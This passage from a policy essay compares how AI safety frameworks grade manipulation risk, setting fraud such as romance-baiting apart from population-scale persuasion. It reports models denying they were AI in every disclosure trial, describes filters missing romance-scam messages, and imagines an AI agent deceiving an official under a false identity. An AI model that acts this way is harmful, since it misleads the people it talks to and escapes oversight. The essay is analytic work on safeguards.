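Llama Guard's result is the most informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, where the wording is threatening, but missed romance-baiting, where each message looks like ordinary friendliness. The other two filters look mainly for abusive language and missed every tax scam as well, so we can learn less about romance-baiting from their failure. A filter sensitive enough to flag "How was your day?" would flag too many ordinary conversations to be useful. Gressel and colleagues suggest analysing whole conversations for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk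 of money. That might work better, but a developer won't see the talk of money if the gang handles the investment elsewhere.

Disclosure did no better in their tests. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the experiment's human persona and asked each one whether it was an AI, using five phrasings 20 times each. None admitted it in any of the 300 trials. A model that always answered honestly would help people who suspect they are talking to an AI and ask, but not when a human operator pastes in a chatbot's replies, which was the routine insiders described.

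### Stopping the payment

Call-backs and payment holds work even if the target is deceived. An accounts clerk who rings the managing director on a number from the staff directory doesn't need to judge whether the earlier voice was real. The check at the New York investment bank stopped a transfer that an employee had already authorised.

The fraud threshold can also measure how much such a check helps. If a hold stops a share *s* of payments and the gang's other costs stay the same, the cost of one success rises to

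*K* / (1 − *s*)

In the romance-baiting example, a hold would have to stop five in six payments to raise *K* from $900 back to the human operator's $5,400. Stopping half would raise it only to $1,800, and many people with modest savings would still be worth targeting.

Payment holds probably work better for fake invoices than for romance-baiting. A company can require a colleague to approve every large transfer, whereas someone who trusts a romantic partner may assure the bank that the investment is real. Banks also have to accept that holds will delay some honest payments. The advantage of holds is that they don't depend on recognising AI or on which company's model the criminal used.

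### Safeguards against population-scale persuasion

Election officials cannot hold a ballot to investigate why the voter changed sides, as a bank can hold a suspicious payment. Safeguards against population-scale persuasion therefore have to act earlier, when they are more likely to interfere with legitimate speech.

Limits on political use show the difficulty. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. This rule is easy to apply to campaigns that identify themselves, but a covert operator has reason to hide its purpose. The rule can also deprive an honest candidate with little money of a cheap way to answer voters' questions. A provider could instead give access to registered campaigns that identify themselves and tell voters they are talking to an AI. OpenAI's framework includes trust-based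 access of this general kind among possible safeguards against malicious users.

Requests for covert propaganda can look as ordinary as a scammer's friendly messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Kenya who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. The user also promoted retail brands with an identical process. Fake public enthusiasm is hard to tell from advertising by the text alone, but a social network's operator can see whether dozens of accounts post similar messages together.

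Accuracy checks protect people from false claims but do not necessarily reduce persuasion. In the 707-issue experiments, one kind of training made a model's claims more accurate and left it about as persuasive as before. More accurate claims would leave voters better informed, but a campaign that selects only convenient facts could still pass every check.

Audits for slant address the risk from popular assistants. An auditor can ask mirrored questions about rival parties, remove the names from the answers, and have reviewers from different political sides judge whether the assistant treated the parties equally. The auditor should be independent, because the assistant's owner may have introduced the slant. The audit has to continue through an election, since the owner can change the assistant's hidden instructions overnight. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about what equal treatment requires,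 especially when the evidence favours one party's claim.

### How companies find and report misuse

Scams and influence operations have appeared together in company misuse reports since at least early 2025. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes one such report, which covered both an influence-for-hire service and recruitment scams. Investigators look for patterns across an account, so they can use similar methods for both. OpenAI (2025) said in October that it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model.

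The administrative work behind a scam is often the clearest sign of it. One network in OpenAI's February 2026 report, probably based in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. It advertised to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and used an AI chatbot as a flirtatious receptionist. A human "mentor" later used ChatGPT to write messages pressing victims for increasingly large payments. The network also used ChatGPT for status reports listing each victim with an estimated final sum to extract, and some workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A filter that checked only the flirtatious messages would have missed these signs.

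OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, and the scammers' messages suggested income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify. These wide ranges imply an average loss of about $70 to $1,350 per victim, whereas romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The smaller sums fit the prediction that cheap conversation makes poorer victims worth pursuing, though scams built on small repeated payments existed before AI.

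Companies also depend on tips from one another because each sees only part of an operation. A messaging company can see a gang contacting strangers, while an AI company can see the gang's drafts and status reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. The network, again probably in Cambodia, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but the total is unknown. In the case described in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), Meta had found related activity on its own platform. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after a tip from OpenAI.

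Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. A capability threshold needs to measure how much AI added, but the Breakout Scale describes the reach of the whole operation.

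The scale also does not measure deception of individuals within a campaign. Anthropic reports that an operation it links to an Iranian opposition group used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because of how its material spread across platforms, and this rating does not measure what the contacts believed or did. OpenAI put the public part of another operation at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to judge its social engineering. Reports on such mixed cases should give the Breakout rating, the number of people the operators approached individually, and what those people disclosed or paid.

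These reports are good evidence that monitoring can catch misuse. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how many scams went unnoticed. Bans may also be temporary. Anthropic expected the operators of one influence campaign to open new accounts, and built ways to detect those accounts.

A company could test its monitoring by having authorised testers run simulated scam and influence accounts without telling investigators which accounts were simulated. It could then publish the share that investigators caught, how long detection took, and how many honest accounts they banned by mistake. Speed matters a great deal for fraud because a gang that defrauds 300 people a month finds about 70 more victims each week until it is banned. For an influence operation targeting an election, the vote is a more useful deadline because a later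 ban can't affect the result.

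## Choosing one manipulation category, two categories or a split

Fraud and population-scale persuasion need different thresholds and safeguards, but a developer could still put both in one category. Developers and regulators have tried several arrangements since 2023, and each covers only some of the harms.

### One persuasion category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The persuasion category covered the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It also included OpenAI's tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). OpenAI graded each model from low to critical and could release it only if the grade, with safeguards in place, was medium or below.

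| Grade | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected it to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an average person | Biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns, typical scams and spear phishing |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Elections |
| Critical | Able to convince "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, democracy |

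The scale accounted well for the effort persuasion takes. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own level with almost no effort. OpenAI compared a model rated medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which is the kind of labour romance-baiting gangs need.

But the hazard changes partway up the scale. The medium grade covers scams, the high grade covers elections, and individual victims reappear only at critical, where the model can convince almost anyone. A fraudster can profit from a far less persuasive model. In the invented romance-baiting example, human operators succeeded with one target in fifty and broke even at $5,400. A cheap model that succeeded with one in ten would break even at $500. It would still fail with 90% of its targets and would not resemble a country-wide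 change agent, so OpenAI could have graded it medium and released it.

The high grade is also hard to test for political persuasion, because a person who changes a whole country usually has a huge audience as well as good arguments. Models have since beaten elite debaters in conversation, but the researchers supplied the audience for both sides, so the result doesn't show whether a model has reached that grade.

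OpenAI said it grouped some risks for efficiency and to keep the list short. In the same document, it said it has separate categories because abilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so a rise in any one category should trigger safeguards without waiting for the rest. The same reasoning is a good argument against giving persuasion and deception a joint grade.

### What OpenAI dropped and what it kept

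OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Its recent models had already reached medium in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from, and on state laws with a similar aim. It said it would address the rest through rules for model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

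These reasons mostly concern politics. A label on a video doesn't protect someone who is texting with a romance scammer, and a ban on campaigning doesn't prevent fake invoices. OpenAI removed fraud from the framework along with political persuasion, but made no separate argument about fraud.

Social engineering remained only under long-range autonomy, as a possible step in an attack that a model carries out without human direction. A romance-baiting gang's use of a model falls outside that category because people direct the model and their aim is to take someone's savings.

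In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights manipulated media, thought "downgrading deception" was a mistake. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might demote risks just as their systems approached them. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than a weapons attack or a cyberattack.

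The critics worried about different things. Radsch was thinking partly of vulnerable individuals, Etzioni wrote about deception, and Fortune's headline was about mass manipulation and disinformation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed commentary, is unusual in separating the hazards. It accepts the removal of persuasion and expresses little concern about models changing people's views, but still some concern about manipulation and deception. With two categories, OpenAI could have dropped one and kept the other.

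The unnamed researcher's defence has weakened since 2025, because several large experiments have measured persuasion before and after conversations with a model. It still holds to some extent for population-scale persuasion, since the harm depends on reach, which a developer can observe only after release. It is less convincing for fraud, because a developer can estimate the cost of a successful deception before release.

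Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, made a different objection. OpenAI's criteria favour harms that are sudden or impossible to reverse, and he doubted that persuasion would stay reversible, because people a model has persuaded may not want to reverse it. He argued that a model at the old critical level could also convince people that it wasn't dangerous, and that no response by society could cope with such a model, so developers should track persuasive ability long before it reaches that level.

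The effects in experiments so far have faded, so there is little sign that current models are near that point, although those experiments mainly tested single conversations. Mowshowitz's argument is a good reason to keep a warning level for persuasion even if today's models fall well below it.

OpenAI may soon change the framework again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after the company's Astra model neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes the same cyber concerns. Neither gives a reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

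### One "harmful manipulation" category

European regulation brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation". Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that a draft Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess.

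The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as using "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" to strategically distort what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" believe or do.

Those methods cover both hazards, but the Code's targets, large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, leave out most victims of fraud. A retired teacher with a pension fits neither category, and an accounts clerk probably doesn't either, even one who can send millions of dollars. A gang that contacts 100,000 people arguably does target a large population, so whether the Code covers a romance scam may depend on how many other people the gang contacts.

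Three companies have since adopted the same heading with different definitions.

| Scheme | Whose beliefs or behaviour must change | Does it cover population-scale persuasion? | Does it cover fraud against individuals? | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Yes | Only if many separate victims count as a large population | None, because each company sets its own |
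| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People in "identified high stakes contexts" who interact with the model | Yes, in those contexts | Possibly, if the total harm is severe | One exploratory level |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | People "at scale" | Yes | Unclear, with phishing and social engineering under cyber risk | None yet |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Mainly the public, through coordinated campaigns | Yes | Not named | None yet |

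Google DeepMind's definition is the most likely to cover fraud. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a level for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company told reporters that it had new tests involving human participants. If high-stakes contexts include personal finance, which Akbulut and colleagues studied along with public policy and health, a model used for investment fraud could reach this level.

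The wording also requires the change to happen over the course of interactions with the model. That fits a chatbot that talks to its victim directly, but it fits less well when a scam worker pastes in a model's replies, and hardly at all when the victim watches a finished video.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the manipulation level in version 3.1, published in April. That was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July. It adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. Google has set these for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not for manipulation. A tracked level would suit fraud well, because fraud already does serious damage without amounting to a catastrophe. Google writes that it may add tracked levels for more risks.

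Microsoft's split of the hazards leaves fraud with no effective threshold. Microsoft added a manipulation category to its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026, after the European Code and new laws in California and New York. It defines manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale" and is still working out how to test for it. Low-level phishing and social engineering appear under cyber risk, at a medium grade that allows release. A model reaches the next grade only if it can help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, so it could become much better at romance-baiting and still be graded medium.

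Microsoft's first round of screening could also miss a model that is good at scamming people. It tests general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and software engineering, and only models with leading results get a deeper assessment. A small, cheap model that chats convincingly but writes poor code might never get one, even though a romance-baiting gang wants cheap conversation. Microsoft plans to replace this screening with more direct tests of each risk.

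OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, then brought manipulation back about thirteen months later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules. Both frameworks are now in effect. OpenAI lists influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples of manipulation, but does not mention fraud.

Its definition of severe harm includes more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The alleged executive-impersonation scheme took about $129 million in under two years, so it would fall far short even if the whole scheme counted as one incident. OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it, so it might cover a model that defrauded people on its own initiative, but it would not cover one that followed a gang's instructions.

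The Code requires more than OpenAI and Microsoft have published. For each of the four risks, a company has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. OpenAI's public document sets no tiers for manipulation, but it is a summary, so OpenAI may have given regulators more detail. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend heavily on reach, but it is a weaker reason to skip pre-release tests for fraud.

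### Fraud under cyber risk, or under its own heading

Meta put fraud under cybersecurity in its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* lists automated scams and frauds among the threats, along with discovering unknown software flaws. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, worked out how an attacker could cause each one, and distinguished skilled from unskilled attackers. Starting from the outcome suits fraud because analysts can ask how victims lose money without first deciding what counts as manipulation. Security teams also know a lot about phishing and fake invoices.

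However, Meta's threshold depended on whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. People already run romance-baiting and executive-impersonation scams without AI. A model can make these scams much cheaper and more common without being the only way to commit them, so under a strict reading it would almost never meet the threshold.

Cyber tests are also a poor match for much of this fraud. They usually measure whether a model can find software flaws or break into a computer, whereas victims of romance-baiting send the money themselves. The tests don't cover population-scale persuasion unless the campaign also involves hacking.

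In announcing its 2026 framework, Meta named chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The framework also identifies possible catastrophic outcomes that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. A developer with a similar framework could put persuasion on a research list and leave fraud under cybersecurity, but would then need a fraud threshold based on cost or scale.

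The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks, has one entry for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and another for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. This helps a researcher who wants evidence on romance scams and would otherwise have to search through election studies. But nobody has to delay a product because of a catalogue entry, so we can learn little from the repository about how two categories would work inside a company.

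UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built tests specifically for fraud and cybercrime, covering romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. Each test simulates a multi-step crime and attackers with different levels of technical skill. The tests measure how useful a model is to a criminal, not whether a victim would believe its output. The inclusion of identity theft also shows that a fraud category would have its own boundary problems, because a thief can steal an identity from a leaked database without deceiving the victim.

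### One grade or two?

The best reason for a single category is that some harms don't clearly belong to either hazard, and a split could leave nobody responsible for them. One example is the influence operation that impersonated a real activist to his contacts. A fraud team could regard it as politics, an elections team could regard it as social engineering, and each could expect the other to deal with it.

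A single category is also practical. Both hazards depend on fluent, confident conversation, so one team is well placed to notice when a new model improves at it. The same team can recruit participants, remove safeguards from the test model and train people to grade transcripts for both. The European Code already uses a single heading, and a company's board would have one fewer category to follow.

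The first reason to use two categories is that they need different tests, since an opinion survey can't show whether a model would succeed at fraud. A developer with one budget for "manipulation" could spend it all on opinion surveys and truthfully report that it had tested the category.

A combined grade can also hide a failure. Suppose a developer scales its persuasion and deception scores so that the threshold for each is 100, then averages them. A model that scores 30 for persuasion and 130 for deception averages 80 and passes, even though it is well over the threshold for deception.

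The developer could fix this by using the higher score, so that 130 fails. But that doesn't help if nobody ran the deception test, because the highest known score would be 30. Missing tests are the bigger problem in practice, since none of the manipulation categories in Europe or at the three companies has a published threshold written for fraud. Even when both tests exist, the safety team can't tell from a single failing grade whether to work with banks or check the assistant for political slant.

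The argument for two categories could also justify many more. Romance-baiting depends on weeks of rapport, and executive impersonation depends on a copied voice, so they also need different tests. If needing different tests were enough to justify separate categories, a framework could end up with one for every kind of scam.

The number of categories should depend on how the harm arises. In romance-baiting and executive impersonation, each loss is harmful on its own, so an assessor can compare the two by the cost of one successful deception. They can share a threshold even if they need different tests. Population-scale persuasion has no comparable unit because its harm lies in the combined effect of many small changes. This difference is a good reason to grade targeted deception and population-scale persuasion separately, but it doesn't require a separate grade for every type of manipulation.

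### One heading with two threat models

A developer can also keep one heading, such as harmful manipulation, and write two threat models under it. Targeted deception and population-scale persuasion each get their own tests, threshold and grade, while one team remains responsible for the whole heading. An entry in a safety report might look like this, with the figures from the invented romance-baiting example:

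| Harmful manipulation | Result | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted deception | Threshold reached | $900 per success, compared with $5,400 for human operators | Stronger account monitoring before release |
| Population-scale persuasion | Not assessed | No test since the previous model | Test before release |

The words "not assessed" matter most here, because a single grade would hide the fact that the developer had tested only for fraud or only for persuasion. The developer also needs a rule for sharing information, so that the team repeats one test after a large jump on the other.

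OpenAI's original persuasion category was fairly close to this design. It contained separate tests of argument and deception, but OpenAI combined the results into one grade. Adding a second grade would have taken little extra work, since the company was already running the tests.

The European Code allows the same approach. Companies have to write an appropriate number of risk scenarios under each heading and report all relevant test results, including any comparisons with humans. Ordinary fraud may fall outside the Code's definition of manipulation, but companies can include it anyway. They also have to look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

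The main objection to a split heading is that its two grades could end up being reported as one, because executives and journalists want a short answer like "manipulation: low" rather than two grades with reasons. The public may not see the details, since the Code requires companies to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, according to CSET. Most of the money could also go to one hazard, whereas with two separate categories, an empty one would be embarrassing and hard to miss.

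These risks are real, but a developer can reduce them by always publishing both grades together. A split heading and two separate categories otherwise use the same tests, thresholds and safeguards, and differ mainly in who handles cases that fall between the two hazards. Two categories would work almost as well as a split heading if the developer wrote down who handles those cases. A single grade loses information under either arrangement.

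### Three mixed cases

The designs differ in how they handle cases that combine features of both hazards. In the table, the single category measures success by the change in average opinion, as one of the published risk analyses does.

| Case | Single category | Two separate categories | One heading, two threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment adverts shown to millions | Misses the harm | The fraud team catches it, if it also monitors mass advertising | The fraud threat model catches it, with an estimate of reach from the persuasion model |
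| Thousands of personalised scam chats at once | Misses the harm | The fraud team catches it | The fraud threat model catches it |
| Sustained manipulation of one senior official | Misses the harm | May fall between the teams | The shared team adds a scenario for it |

Suppose a fake video of a famous investor promotes a fraudulent trading site to five million people. One viewer in a thousand follows the link, and 2% of those lose $5,000 each, so 100 people lose $500,000 in total. A survey of all the viewers would find almost no effect, because only one in 50,000 lost money.

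A fraudulent advert that deceives 100 people belongs in the fraud threat model, with an extra step for how people come to see it, because each victim's loss would be just as bad if the other 99 had ignored the advert. It differs from the usual picture of targeted deception in that its audience is as large as a political campaign's and nobody chose the viewers individually. The most useful safeguards may come from banks and from the company that sells the advertising space, which can check who is paying.

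The scam chats are easier to classify as targeted deception, although phrases such as "at scale" suggest population-scale persuasion. A gang that ran 10,000 AI conversations at $10 each would spend $100,000 on them, plus $80,000 on the final stage. If 2% of the targets paid an average of $2,000, the gang would take $400,000 from 200 people and make a profit of $220,000. With human operators at $100 per conversation, it would lose $680,000. The harm grows because AI makes each conversation cheap, and a test of cost per success would show that directly.

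Microsoft's definition could cover these chats, since they distort the beliefs of thousands of people. But a developer that tested only for changes in political opinion would learn very little about them. To reach OpenAI's $1 billion figure, the gang would have to take $2,000 from each of 500,000 victims. At a 2% success rate, that would require 25 million conversations, and someone would still have to decide whether to count them as one incident.

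Deceiving a senior official is the hardest case because there is one target, but most of the harm falls on the public. For example, an AI agent might pose as an independent policy researcher and correspond for six months with an official who awards public contracts. It sends useful, accurate briefings that leave out one supplier's safety record, and the official eventually chooses that supplier.

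The European Code covers this case because the official is a high-stakes decision-maker, and Google's reference to high-stakes contexts could cover it too. Microsoft's phrase "at scale" fits badly because the agent influences one person. OpenAI's definition might apply if the agent were part of a wider campaign.

The usual thresholds, based on cost and average effect, work poorly here. If the contract is worth $500 million to the supplier, even a 1% chance of success would justify spending $5 million, so making the conversation cheaper hardly matters. The average effect on thousands of strangers is also a poor guide, because officials have staff and rules, and rivals send them other information. Researchers could instead ask former officials to make a series of fictional decisions over several weeks, with some receiving messages from a model and others from a skilled human, and count how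 many decisions each persuader changed.

The false identity makes this targeted deception, and the safeguards resemble those against executive impersonation. Staff can check who the researcher is, and a second official can review the decision. If the same one-sided briefings came from an assistant that the official knew was an AI, the official might hold no false belief, and with only one target, the case wouldn't be population-scale persuasion as usually defined either. With two strict categories, each team could correctly say the case wasn't theirs, which is the strongest practical reason for a shared heading.

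### A decision procedure

1. Describe one complete case, including who acts, whom the model influences, what that person does and who suffers the harm.
2. Ask whether the harm to one victim would be just as bad if the actor had reached nobody else. If it would, start with the threat model for targeted deception. If the harm appears only when many small effects add up, start with population-scale persuasion.
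3. If the case fits neither threat model, write a separate scenario and give a named person responsibility for it. Do the same when one person's decision could harm many others.
4. Choose a test that resembles the harmful outcome. For fraud, count harmless acts that stand in for payment and report the cost of each success. For population-scale persuasion, measure the lasting change against a control group and estimate reach separately.
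5. Give each hazard its own threshold and grade. Never average the grades, and write "not assessed" where there is no adequate test.
6. Connect each threshold to safeguards that act on that hazard. If one score rises sharply, repeat the test for the other.
7. Put both grades under one heading if the same team can manage them. Use two headings if different teams or laws govern them, and write down who handles mixed cases.
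8. Combine the grades only if tests on many models show that one score reliably predicts the other beyond general ability, and if the same safeguards work against both hazards.
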